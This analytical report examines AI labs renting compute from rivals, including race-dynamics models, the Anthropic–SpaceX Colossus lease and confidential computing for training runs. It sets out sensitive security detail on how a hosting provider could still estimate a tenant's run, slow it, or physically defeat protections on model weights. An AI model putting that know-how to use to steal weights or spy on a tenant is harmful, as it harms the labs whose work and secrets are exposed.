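A more basic assumption is that safety slows development. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) states that developing advanced AI is faster and easier without regard for safety. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) assume that firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. In their model, firms race when the market is above a certain size, even though they expect racing to leave them worse off on average. They also find that splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed.

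The trade-off between safety and competitiveness is surely real for some precautions, such as delaying a release for further tests, but it is less clear for others. A model that does not follow instructions is hard to sell, so some work on making models reliable also helps a lab compete. If most safety work were like that, learning that a rival was close could lead a lab to do more of it.

The assumption that capabilities are fixed is the easiest to reject. In the newer models, capabilities grow, so a firm can also use information about its rival to respond to what the rival does. The 2013 model leaves no time for a response. Its Δ/*e* rule helps explain why a close race tempts labs to cut safety, but it can't show how a lab would behave over several years of watching a competitor.

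### Experiments with people

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes an experiment in which pairs of people played a simple race game. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved them one and a half steps and earned them more immediately. But each Unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which it had a one-in-five chance of ending each round.

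Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful and that people's attitudes to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. People were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. In the fullest model, their odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high in the baseline case. People who were behind tended to choose Unsafe more often than people who were ahead.

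The pattern for race position is fragile, because it was statistically significant only when the analysis accounted for players' first choices, and then only just. Since the researchers looked for these patterns after their original predictions had failed, another experiment would need to confirm them. A more basic problem is that Fernández Domingos and Han never varied what the players knew. The results suggest that people respond to a rival's position and behaviour when they can see them, but don't show whether hiding this information would have made the players more or less careful. The setback also affected only the player who took the risk, unlike a disaster that affects everyone.

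*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) ran the same kind of race with frontier language models as the players and found that they used more extreme strategies than people do. Neither study shows how a company with a board, customers and billions of dollars to consider would decide.

### When only the provider can see

None of these models fits a provider that competes with its tenant. Armstrong et al. and Emery-Xu et al. always give every team the same kind of knowledge. In Hopenhayn and Squintani's model, progress is either secret for both firms or visible to both. Fudenberg and Koh apply the same delay to both firms in each of their models.

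This case can't be treated as a midpoint between "private" and "public", because a firm's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do, and a tenant knows that its provider can see some of its work. A provider that learned it was just behind might cut safety just enough to overtake the tenant, which couldn't see this and so couldn't respond. But the provider might relax if it learned it was well ahead. Without a model of this situation, we can't say which effect would be larger on average.

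A compute provider is less likely than an outsider to overestimate how much compute its tenant is using, which removes one reason to race. The tenant doesn't have similar information about the provider, so it could mistake the provider's silence for progress, especially as months pass.

One-sided knowledge is also a weak basis for a mutual slowdown. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm's temptation to cheat depends on how long its rival would take to notice. A provider would quickly notice its tenant starting a large run on its machines, so the tenant has less reason to cheat. But the provider could speed up its own work without the tenant noticing. The paper doesn't cover unequal delays, but its reasoning implies that whether a pact holds depends on how long the slower side takes to notice cheating, since the pact fails if either side would gain by breaking it.

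The provider's advantage is probably smaller than the term "public information" suggests. In Hopenhayn and Squintani's model, each firm knows how much the other spends on research even when progress is secret, and only the results are hidden. A provider that sees chips and power readings mostly learns what the model assumes both firms already know. It would come close to the model's public condition only if it were also told how well the tenant's unreleased AI models perform, as some partnership agreements may require.

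Partial knowledge can also lead to mistakes. A provider that sees a rival's failed training run end may think the rival has finished its model, and hurry to release its own model.

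## How does renting from a rival change the race?

Renting from a rival changes the race even if no secrets leak. The provider can withdraw computing power that its tenant relies on, and can use the rent to fund its own next model. The best-documented case is Anthropic's lease of SpaceX's Colossus data centres. Either company can end the lease at fairly short notice, yet they more than doubled the monthly payments between May and October 2026. The lease has probably helped Anthropic move faster, and there is little sign that it has made either company race less.

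### What Anthropic and SpaceX agreed

The first deal, announced on 6 May 2026, gave Anthropic more than 300 megawatts at SpaceX's Colossus 1 in Memphis. Anthropic said this would let it raise the usage limits on its products, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026). Two weeks later, SpaceX disclosed in its share-sale documents that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). By June the lease covered about 325,000 GPUs, some of them at the newer Colossus II site.

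Anthropic and SpaceX kept enlarging their compute agreement. In September, Reuters reported that a confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus gave a ceiling of $84.5 billion, according to 龙's *Anthropic与SpaceX算力协议规模曝光*. In its public filing a month later, Anthropic raised the ceiling to $120.5 billion. It expected SpaceX to deliver the last of the capacity in December.

| Disclosed in 2026 | Monthly payment at full rate | Total | When either side can first give 90 days' notice |
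|---|---|---|---|
| May, by SpaceX | $1.25 billion | Nearly $45 billion | No initial period mentioned |
| June, by SpaceX | $1.25 billion | About $45 billion | After three months |
| September, by Reuters | Not reported | Up to $84.5 billion | Not reported; 90-day exit for most of the terms |
| October, by Anthropic | About $3.1 billion | Up to $120.5 billion | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other |

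The totals are much larger than what either side has to honour. Cape Fear Advisors, in *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, calculated that the firm commitment was about $3.8 billion under the terms first disclosed. It put the earliest possible end dates under the October terms at early April 2027 for the first agreement and the end of May for the second. Google's lease from SpaceX is similar. Google pays $920 million a month and can leave on 90 days' notice from 2027, according to Kowalski (2026), *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*.

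### Why the lease is short

According to Cape Fear Advisors, Elon Musk wrote on X on 28 May that SpaceX's lease to Anthropic ran for 180 days, that either side could cancel it with 90 days' notice, and that the short term was "our request, not Anthropic's". Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term* quotes his reason as "we might need the compute back". The 180 days match the June prospectus, which combines an initial three months with 90 days' notice.

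That is the closest thing to a reported right to reclaim the machines. The terms quoted from the two companies' filings include no faster way to get them back, so SpaceX would have to give three months' notice.

SpaceX also had a legal use for the exit clause. The day after Musk's post, SEC staff asked whether SpaceX had considered filing the Anthropic contracts publicly. A company must file a contract publicly if its business is "substantially dependent" on it. SpaceX answered that a right to leave on 90 days' notice was inconsistent with such dependence. The clause therefore helped SpaceX keep the contracts private, so Musk's explanation may be incomplete.

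The October terms fit Musk's account less well. SpaceX leased out more chips and postponed the first notice date from August 2026 to early 2027, which a company that badly wanted its chips back would be unlikely to do. Anthropic may have insisted on the longer period in return for the larger order, but SpaceX accepted it, and apparently valued the rent more than the freedom to reclaim the machines that winter.

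### How a provider could slow its tenant

The most direct way for a lab to slow a rival that rents its compute is to end the lease. The 325,000 GPUs in the June agreement equal at least a quarter of the capacity Epoch AI estimated Anthropic had at the end of 2025. Both Anthropic and the lease have grown a great deal since.

A rough calculation shows how much such a loss might slow a lab's research. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development, about four times the $2.4 billion it spent on serving customers. Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute divided in the same way, so 80 go to research. If it loses 25 units and continues to serve all its customers, it has 55 left for research. In Tadepalli's model, where software progress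 depends on both research labour and research compute, this slows progress by about 15%. If the lab needs six months to replace the lost compute, it loses just under a month of progress.

The actual delay could be longer, because engineers would have to move the work, or shorter, because a lab would presumably drop its least promising experiments first. Losing a month hardly matters to a lab with a long lead, but it might matter a lot in close races, which are the most dangerous in models of racing.

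By the same calculation, it makes little difference that SpaceX's chips mostly serve Claude's users. Without those chips, Anthropic would have to limit customers' usage again or take machines from research.

Deliberate delay is harder to detect than termination. Many data centres open late for innocent reasons, so a provider that finished its own building before the tenant's could blame a late substation. In a shared cloud, a provider could also give its own researchers the first delivery of a new chip. The tenant would still get everything in its contract, but it would get the new chips a few months after its competitor.

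A provider with a short lease can also ask for more money. Google's lease from SpaceX covers about 110,000 GPUs and works out to about $8,400 per GPU each month, compared with about $3,800 for Anthropic under the June terms. Google may be getting newer chips, so the prices aren't directly comparable, but SpaceX can now tell Anthropic that Google pays more than twice as much per GPU.

### What limits that power

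The rent is the most obvious limit. In the third quarter of 2026, 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue came from one unnamed customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue*). That was about $5.0 billion. At the full rate, Anthropic will pay $9.3 billion a quarter, and SpaceX would lose $3.1 billion for each month the machines stood empty.

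If SpaceX evicted Anthropic, the space might not stand empty for long. SpaceX told the SEC that it could easily find other customers, and Musk says Google wants more capacity. If SpaceX could fill the space within a month or two, the eviction would cost it a few billion dollars. That's a lot to pay to slow a competitor by a few weeks, but perhaps not too much for a company that thought it was about to win the race.

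The contract firmly protects Anthropic only until the first notice dates, after which its security depends on its other suppliers. Anthropic expects to spend at least $518 billion over a decade with six partners, mostly under deals it can't cancel, according to KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, which draws on a draft prospectus seen by Reuters. Those deals commit Anthropic to paying but don't guarantee that buildings will open on time, and Anthropic warns investors that some contracted capacity "may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered" if its partners can't raise money.

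Replacing SpaceX quickly would also take a great deal of extra capacity. At the full rate, SpaceX would cost $37 billion a year, while Cape Fear Advisors counted about $45.8 billion of longer-term commitments falling due in the year to September 2027. Most of the more conditional projects come too late to help, since only about $4.3 billion of their $213.8 billion is due by then.

Several of Anthropic's potential suppliers are also its competitors. Because it rents from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX, no single rival can shut it down, but independent firms may not be able to replace the capacity if a rival withdraws. In October Musk wrote that lenders had almost entirely stopped funding companies without substantial income from outside AI data centres. He sells a competing service and has an incentive to disparage smaller firms, but if he is right, labs will have to rely even more on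 rivals that can pay for construction out of their other businesses.

Anthropic's longer-term answer is to control more of its own sites. Its Anthropic Direct programme reserves data centre space early and leaves the choice of chips until later. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, its commitments include more than $160 billion for TPUs from the chip company Broadcom. A rival can't turn off machines in a building it doesn't run. But Google designs the TPU, so Anthropic would still depend on a competitor for later generations of the chip.

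### The cost of leaving

A tenant can only threaten to leave if it could actually do so. FTC staff divided the obstacles into contractual and technical ones.

The main contractual obstacle to switching providers is the spending commitment. A lab that has promised a provider billions of dollars must pay even if it moves its work, so it would pay twice for the same computing. Some agreements also restricted a lab's dealings with other clouds. Microsoft, for example, was once OpenAI's exclusive provider. A lab may also hesitate to leave a provider it hopes will invest more. Staff add that providers may charge egress fees for moving data out, and AI labs have a lot of data.

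Technical obstacles to leaving a cloud come largely from the chips. Software written for one make of accelerator often won't run on another without substantial changes. Amazon's development tools, for example, work only with Amazon's chips, and Nvidia's CUDA platform works only with Nvidia's. When the FTC published its study in January 2025, Amazon and Google offered their accelerators only through their own clouds, so a lab using those chips had to change chips if it left.

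OpenAI's move to Microsoft's cloud gives some idea of how long it takes to switch providers. The companies agreed in July 2019 that OpenAI would transfer its services to Azure. Changes to OpenAI's public code suggest that it was still moving in December 2020, 17 months later. OpenAI was much smaller then, so it had far less to move but also fewer engineers to do the work.

By these standards, Colossus should be one of the easier sites for Anthropic to leave, because the lease is short and many companies rent out the Nvidia GPUs it uses. By contrast, Anthropic has a contract with Amazon until 2036 and trains its models there on Trainium, a chip few other companies could offer. Amazon can't end the relationship as quickly as SpaceX can, but if it raised prices or delivered late, Anthropic would find it harder to go elsewhere.

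Anthropic has reduced its dependence on any one provider by writing software for Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs, so it can move some work between providers without starting again. Keeping three versions of the software working is expensive, and spare capacity on another make of chip may not be available when Anthropic needs it.

### Competition for chips inside the provider

A provider that builds its own models has to decide whether its next chips go to its researchers, its cloud customers or its consumer products. According to the FTC's study, one provider complained internally that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of its scarce GPUs, and that the discounts encouraged hoarding. Another internal document from 2023 described a growing number of startups that a provider couldn't serve because they needed GPUs in short bursts and couldn't sign long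 contracts.

CNBC has reported friction at Google over chips sold to outside labs, and Google's contracts may help explain it. Google is committed to supplying Anthropic until 2033, yet it rents GPUs for Gemini Enterprise from SpaceX at about $11 billion a year. If Google had kept more TPUs for itself, it might have needed to rent less from SpaceX. But some of its cloud customers may specifically want Nvidia hardware, so the lease doesn't prove that Anthropic's order left Gemini short of compute.

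At SpaceX the conflict is more open. Udinmwen (2026), in *'Sell compute because we can't compete'*, reports that Musk told engineers that wasting GPUs was a firing offence, and that he sidelined internal projects such as Grok Imagine, the company's image and video generator. Because Anthropic and Google will pay billions to use the chips, SpaceX engineers now have to show that a training run is worth more than the rent those chips could earn.

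### Does a provider that rents out chips leave the race?

SpaceX told investors that it had "sufficient capacity" for both its own models and its tenants, as quoted in WIRED's *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $15 Billion a Year*. In May it was training Grok 5 at Colossus II while leasing other capacity to Anthropic, according to the prospectus passage reproduced by Willison (2026).

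The first lease did very little harm to SpaceX's own AI work, because the data centre suited Anthropic's needs better than SpaceX's. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, reports Bloomberg's finding that SpaceX engineers had struggled to use Colossus 1 for Grok. The site had a mixture of chips and an ageing network, and its connections to two other campuses more than 10 miles away were too slow.

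The larger lease is harder to explain this way. At June's price per GPU, $3.1 billion a month would rent about 800,000 GPUs. The actual number is probably lower because newer chips cost more, but the lease still covers more than one unsuitable building. Udinmwen reports that SpaceX now makes more than half its money by renting compute to Anthropic and Google. That is plausible, since at the full rates the two tenants would provide about 56% of SpaceX's revenue if its other revenue stayed at the third-quarter level.

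The rent could pay for another attempt at the frontier, depending on how SpaceX uses it. SpaceX's capital expenditure in the second quarter was $18 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX stock falls 8% as first earnings beat is overshadowed* (2026). Full rent from Anthropic and Google would come to about $12 billion a quarter, or two-thirds of that. But SpaceX also builds rockets and satellites, and some of the new data centres are for the tenants themselves.

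Because the leases are short, SpaceX can collect rent while Grok is behind, then take back some of the machines if its researchers find something worth training at a larger scale. But taking them back could get steadily harder, because shareholders will get used to the income and researchers whose projects lose their chips may leave for a lab that has some. According to Udinmwen, Musk has warned that renting might be more profitable than developing new AI.

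Google and Amazon face less of a choice. Both were large cloud companies before they had frontier models, and they can pay for research and new data centres from other income. Renting to Anthropic leaves them with fewer chips for their own work in the short run, but nothing suggests that either has withdrawn from the race as a result.

### Does renting speed up the frontier?

On the simplest view, renting speeds up AI development by putting idle chips to work. SpaceX described the Anthropic deal as a chance to "monetize unused compute capacity", according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. Anthropic was short of compute and used the new chips mainly to serve Claude's subscribers, which freed more of its other machines for research.

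The chips might not have stayed idle without Anthropic, however. SpaceX says it could easily have found another customer, which is believable in such a severe shortage. If so, the lease mattered mostly because of who got the chips. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) ranked Anthropic ahead of both OpenAI and SpaceX. Moving chips from a trailing lab to the leading one probably advanced the frontier more than renting them to a bank or a retailer would have.

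Being able to lease out spare capacity also makes it less risky for a company to build a huge data centre, so it will probably build more of them. This effect may be larger than the one-off gain from filling Colossus 1, but nobody has measured it.

### Does it keep more labs in contention?

Anthropic is good evidence that renting from a rival changes the race, since the company reached the front on other companies' hardware. Reflection, a much smaller lab, also rents from SpaceX. The rent helps SpaceX keep paying for Grok.

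Smaller labs may still lose out, because one very large tenant can use up capacity that would have supplied dozens of them. FTC staff found signs that the big partnerships had at times left providers with too little compute for startups. They also noted that a provider with shares in one lab might have a reason to limit what it supplied to others. Renting seems to have helped a few labs that place very large orders, and has perhaps made it harder for other labs to join them.

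Renting compute from a rival could make the race safer or more dangerous. An extra competitor tends to shrink the leader's lead, while more chips for the leader widen it, and the SpaceX leases may have done both. In most models of racing, a smaller lead is more dangerous.

### Does mutual dependence restrain rivals?

Anthropic needs SpaceX's chips and SpaceX earns a large part of its income from Anthropic, so each has a reason not to harm the other. The deal's history partly supports this. Musk attacked Claude as "misanthropic and evil", IBTimes UK reported, but the two companies still raised the monthly payments from $1.25 billion to $3.1 billion.

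But each company depends on the other only as far as it lacks alternatives, and that changes with the market. While chips are scarce, SpaceX can replace Anthropic more easily than Anthropic can replace SpaceX. In a glut the reverse would be true, and SpaceX would have hundreds of thousands of GPUs with no tenant. Anthropic already has a financial reason to leave. It spent 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute in the third quarter, up from 48 cents in the second, and blamed expensive short-term capacity for much of the fall in its profit margin. Cape Fear Advisors expects the SpaceX lease to be the first that Anthropic gives up.

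Even if Anthropic and SpaceX depended heavily on each other, that would mainly discourage them from cutting each other off, and wouldn't give either a reason to develop AI more slowly. Anthropic has to increase its revenue to pay the rent, which pushes it to release better models sooner, and SpaceX earns more when its tenant needs more chips. A provider could threaten to end a lease unless the tenant slows down or takes more precautions, but there is no public evidence that any provider has tried.

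## Can confidential computing hide a run from the machine's owner?

Confidential computing can make it much harder for a provider to read a tenant's weights, code and training data, but it does little to hide a run's size or timing. It already works on single servers, with little overhead for a lab serving a finished model. Training across a cluster is harder to protect. The technique is weakest against a provider that owns the building and designed the chips. Anthropic rents from two such providers, Amazon (Trainium) and Google (TPUs).

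### Isolation, attestation and keys

Ordinary encryption protects data while it is stored or sent over a network. But a processor has to decrypt the data before computing on it, and whoever controls the machine can then read it. In a shared cloud, the provider controls the machine through a hypervisor that runs beneath the tenant's operating system.

Confidential computing keeps the hypervisor from reading a run's data. The processor sets up an isolated area, called a trusted execution environment, and encrypts its memory with keys that the provider's software never receives. The hypervisor can still start and stop the environment, but if it reads the memory it gets only encrypted data. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes a current version, in which an Intel processor protects a whole virtual machine and the protection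 extends to Nvidia GPUs.

A dishonest provider could start an ordinary virtual machine and tell the tenant it was a confidential one. Attestation should expose this. As the environment starts, the hardware takes a fingerprint of the software it loads. It signs the fingerprint and a record of its settings with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The tenant checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one it expected. If someone has altered the software, the two won't match.

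The tenant withholds its secrets until attestation succeeds. A program called a key broker holds the key to the encrypted weights and, as Nvidia describes the process, releases it only then. The broker has to run somewhere the provider can't tamper with it.

Attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that it is well written. A bug in the tenant's training program could still leak data from a genuine environment.

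### One training job, from upload to saved weights

Suppose a lab trains a model on a rival's server with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. The table follows the job, drawing on Asad and Grunseid's account and Nvidia's technical description, Nertney and Mandakolathur's *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (2025). The lab has to arrange encryption for stored files itself.

| Stage | What happens | Where the data is readable |
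|---|---|---|
| Upload | The lab encrypts its code and data and sends them to the provider's storage | On the lab's own machines |
| Start | The processor creates the environment, agrees on keys with the GPUs and attests | No secrets have arrived yet |
| Key release | The broker sends the key, and the environment decrypts the files | Inside the environment |
| Transfer to the GPUs | The driver encrypts the data again and leaves it in shared memory for the GPUs to collect | Only at the two ends |
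| Training | Each GPU decrypts its share and calculates | Inside each GPU's package |
| Exchange between GPUs | Each GPU encrypts the results it sends to the others | Inside each GPU's package |
| Saving | The training program encrypts a copy of the weights and stores it | Inside the environment, and wherever the storage key is |
| Shutdown | The hardware destroys its temporary keys | Nowhere on the server |

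Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* that the design trusts only the processor and GPU packages, so the hardware must encrypt whatever travels between them. A package, as in the table, is the sealed unit that contains a chip and its closest memory. The provider's software can read the shared memory used for transfers, but that memory holds only encrypted data.

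A lab can easily lose the protection of confidential computing when it saves the model's weights. If the provider manages the lab's storage keys, the provider could read the finished model without touching the protected server.

### What Nvidia, Google and Amazon offer

Nvidia has extended its confidential computing with each generation of GPU. On Hopper GPUs, such as the H100, a single confidential virtual machine can use eight GPUs, but they exchange data without encrypting it. B200 GPUs, from the later Blackwell generation, encrypt the data exchanged among up to eight GPUs. According to Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions*, the Vera Rubin NVL72 combines 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs into a single protected domain. VentureBeat described it as the first platform to offer confidential computing across a whole rack.

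In October 2026 Nvidia introduced Confidential Bare Metal, a version of its confidential computing for frontier labs. It lets them run sensitive work on dedicated servers in other companies' clouds while managing all the software themselves, according to Jiemian News (2026), *英伟达扩展机密计算服务*. Nvidia also extended its protection to Grace Blackwell NVL72 racks. In Nvidia's documentation, the infrastructure's owner is outside the trust boundary, but the tenant still has to trust its own administrators and host software. This suits a lab that leases whole clusters from a competitor better than the earlier products did.

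*NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI business, among the cloud providers adopting Nvidia's confidential computing. According to Nvidia's product page, SpaceXAI and Dell also use it to protect proprietary model weights on customers' premises. Neither page shows whether Anthropic's lease includes the same protection.

Google Cloud offers confidential machines with Nvidia GPUs. *Google Cloud Expands Confidential Computing for AI Workloads Globally* (2026) describes a preview of machines with RTX PRO 6000 GPUs. Nvidia's *Supported Platforms* lists that GPU for single-GPU use only, so these machines are unsuitable for training a frontier model. Jiemian News reports that Google is also extending confidential computing to its A4X Max machines, which use 72-GPU racks and are much more suitable.

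The best-known example of confidential computing on Google's TPUs is Private AI Compute, announced in November 2025, which runs Gemini for consumers in protected environments. Google is serving its own model on its own chips, so the service provides little evidence about whether an outside lab could train on thousands of TPUs without Google being able to see the run.

Lee and colleagues note that Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer confidential virtual machines that protect the main processor. Amazon also relies on its Nitro System, hardware and software that it says give its staff no way to log in to a customer's server or read its memory. If so, that is a serious barrier to a curious employee, but the tenant still has to rely on Amazon's design and its description of that design. The measurements below all concern Nvidia GPUs, so they don't show the overhead of similar protection on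 Trainium, where Anthropic trains.

### The cost on one server

Asad and Grunseid ran the same jobs with and without protection on one server with eight B200s. They work at Confidential.ai, so they have a stake in the results, but they published the unfavorable ones as well as the favorable ones.

| Job | Cost of protection |
|---|---|
| Serving a large model on four GPUs | 1.5% less output |
| Serving the same model on eight GPUs | About 3% less output |
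| Serving it on eight GPUs with short answers | 14% less output |
| Serving a small model on one GPU with unmodified software | 34% to 39% less output |
| Training a model that uses only some of its weights for each token | 11% more time |
| Training a conventional model with 16-bit numbers | 13% more time |
| Training the same conventional model with 8-bit numbers | 24% more time |

The arithmetic itself runs at almost full speed. Sending commands to the GPU is slower, because encryption adds about 12 millionths of a second to each one, and serving software may send nearly 200 commands for each step of output. When Asad and Grunseid bundled all the commands in a synthetic test into one, the slowdown fell from 141% to 4%. Software can therefore remove most of this delay, and Nvidia says well-configured serving reaches up to 98% of unprotected speed.

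The slowdown is harder to avoid in training, because the GPUs must exchange results at every step and encryption slows those exchanges by roughly 10% to 18%. Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole training slowdown to this. They call it a hardware floor, though a lab can reduce it by dividing the work so that the GPUs exchange less data.

A 13% penalty would add 12 days to a 90-day run. On 100,000 GPUs, at the roughly $3,800 per GPU per month that Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX in June, the extra time would cost about $150 million. That may be worth paying to keep a model from a rival, but in a close race the delay could matter more than the money. This estimate also uses the penalty for one server, and the penalty across 12,500 servers would probably be higher.

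### From one server to a cluster

Lee and colleagues show why protection gets more expensive as GPUs are added. In a common way of combining results, the GPUs pass pieces of data around a ring. With *n* GPUs, each piece needs 2(*n* − 1) steps to reach everyone. At each step a GPU encrypts what it sends and decrypts what it receives, so each round takes 4(*n* − 1) such operations per GPU. The largest model they tested, GPT-2 XL, needed 142 rounds for each training step. On four GPUs that makes:

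4 × 142 × (4 − 1) = 1,704 operations

Across the six models tested, training on four GPUs took 8.7 times as long on average with confidential computing as without it, and GPT-2 XL took nearly 42 times as long. Sending fewer, larger messages reduced GPT-2 XL's training time to about three times the unprotected time.

These figures are far worse than Asad and Grunseid's, mainly because Nvidia hadn't yet released the drivers for protected training on several GPUs, so Lee and colleagues had to imitate the encryption in software. They also trained GPT-2 XL on only one example at a time per GPU, so the GPUs did very little calculation relative to the time they spent communicating. Blackwell GPUs now have dedicated encryption circuits for the links between them, according to a reply on Nvidia's developer forum under *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* Lee and colleagues'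 results are now too pessimistic for a single server, but communication is still the likely source of slowdowns in a cluster.

The protected path between servers is much slower. Normally a network card can fetch data straight from a GPU's memory. Nvidia's confidential mode blocked this on the system that Asad and Grunseid used, so data had to travel from the GPU to its server's processor, across the network to the other server's processor, and then to that server's GPU. The protected link between processor and GPU carried between 3.5 and about 10 gigabytes a second in their tests, compared with about 52 without protection. This hardly affects a lab that serves a model, because it can load the weights once and leave them on the GPUs, but a lab that trains across many servers would have to use the slow path at every step. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure how much this would slow training.

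Newer hardware should reduce the problem. A standard called TDISP would let GPUs and network cards join the protected environment directly, but the tested system didn't yet support it. Vera Rubin racks keep the traffic among 72 GPUs inside one protected domain, and Nvidia says its DOCA software can encrypt network traffic at up to 800 gigabits a second. But a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would need about 1,400 such racks, and the model's updates would have to travel between them.

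Confidential mode also makes a large run harder to manage. It disables the detailed performance measurements that engineers use to find out why a program is slow. Nvidia provides a development mode that restores them, but it would give a lab's most valuable run little protection. Whenever a technician replaces a failed server, the new one must also attest before joining the run.

Serving a finished model is easier to protect than training one, because each copy needs only a small group of chips. According to Nvidia, Apple is expanding Private Cloud Compute, which runs AI features for its customers, onto Google Cloud using Nvidia's confidential computing. Apple and Google sell rival phone software, so Apple is trusting a competitor's data centres, as an AI lab would if it used a rival lab's compute. But Apple isn't training a frontier model there.

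### What the provider can still see

Encryption doesn't stop a provider from counting the chips it rents out, noting when they are busy, or reading the electricity meter. Heim and colleagues treat such records as non-confidential.

With confidential mode on, the provider loses much of the telemetry from inside each server. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the mode disables the GPU's performance counters. It also limits the server's management controller, which normally lets technicians reach almost everything, to basic information about the card's health.

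The provider can still measure a GPU's power draw with sensors outside the chip. In one of Asad and Grunseid's serving tests, a GPU using confidential computing drew 545 watts and one without it drew 577, a difference far too small to hide a run. A provider that operates the network can also measure how much encrypted data passes between machines, and when.

Confidential computing hides the utilisation but none of the other figures a provider needs to estimate the size of a run. The provider can guess the utilisation and still get the order of magnitude right.

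Encryption mainly makes it harder for a trailing provider to catch up by copying its tenant's methods, and does much less to hide where the tenant stands in the race.

The tenant also remains just as dependent on the host. Nertney and Mandakolathur say that confidential computing can't prevent a host from disconnecting the network or cutting the power.

### An adversary that owns the building

Nvidia designed its protection to withstand "basic physical attacks", such as eavesdropping on the connections between chips, but lists "sophisticated physical attacks" as out of scope. This limit is sensible for most customers, but less so for a lab training on a competitor's machines, because the competitor employs the data centre's guards and repair technicians.

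In 2025, several academic teams showed that people with physical access to a server could defeat some of the protections in Intel's and AMD's processors. One team also undermined the processor attestation that Nvidia's protection partly depends on. Intel and AMD replied that their products aren't designed to stop physical attacks of this kind, which is consistent with the limits they had already published. But this doesn't help a lab whose main concern is the owner of the servers it rents.

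The researchers worked on individual servers in laboratories. They didn't show that anyone could do the same in a working data centre without the tenant noticing, and tampering with a long training run would carry a particular risk of disrupting it. But a thief needs to succeed only once, and a model in service runs on a great many machines, with a full set of weights in each group that runs it.

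A tenant that leases an entire building could add its own guards, cameras and seals, which would be much harder in a shared data centre. These measures cost far less than the chips, and an attacker who wanted to stay undetected would have to deceive people as well as defeat the hardware.

### When the provider also designs the chip

When a lab trains on Nvidia GPUs in a competitor's data centre, Nvidia vouches for the chips, so the competitor would need Nvidia's help or a way to break the protection to fake an attestation. Nvidia isn't entirely neutral, because it also develops models, including the Nemotron series. But it sells chips to nearly every lab and would risk that business by helping one spy on another.

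With a TPU or a Trainium chip, the provider designs the hardware and controls its firmware, the basic software built into it. If the provider also signs the attestations, the tenant is relying on the provider's word that the chip is protecting it. The attestations could still be useful, because an outside intruder or a single dishonest employee shouldn't be able to forge the provider's signature. But they offer little protection against a decision by the provider's management.

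Outside checks could help, for example if a provider published its firmware and let an independent laboratory examine the chips. Google already lets customers of its Confidential Space service use Intel's Trust Authority to verify attestations. But confirming that a signature is genuine doesn't establish that the chip does what its designer claims.

Anthropic works with Amazon's chip designers on future versions of Trainium, so it may have a better idea than most tenants of what the chip can hide. But that work wouldn't let Anthropic inspect every chip that Amazon installs.

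### RAND's security levels

RAND, a US research institute, grades protection by the strongest attacker it should stop. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues define five levels:

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy opportunity |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable institutions, such as leading state hacking programmes |
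| SL5 | Those institutions' highest-priority operations |

They recommend confidential computing as one of several measures, along with keeping fewer copies of the weights and letting fewer people use them.

A competing provider is hard to place on this scale. It has more engineers and money than a criminal syndicate and doesn't need to break in. But it has shareholders, customers and a legal department, so it has much more to lose than a foreign intelligence service. The scale measures what an attacker could do, but with a large cloud company it is harder to judge whether it would try.

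Renting from several providers makes high security harder to achieve. The blogger elsiejang1 argues in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that a model is only as secure as the least secure chip and data centre that hold its weights. A lab that spreads its work to avoid depending on one rival may therefore give more rivals a chance to copy its model.

### The dispute over insiders at cloud providers

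In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic was probably breaking its own security policy by hosting Claude with Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In that policy, Anthropic promised that models requiring its ASL-3 standard, which is separate from RAND's scale, would be highly protected against most attackers, including "corporate espionage teams". An update on 14 May 2025 had excluded "sophisticated insiders", people with access to systems that process the weights.

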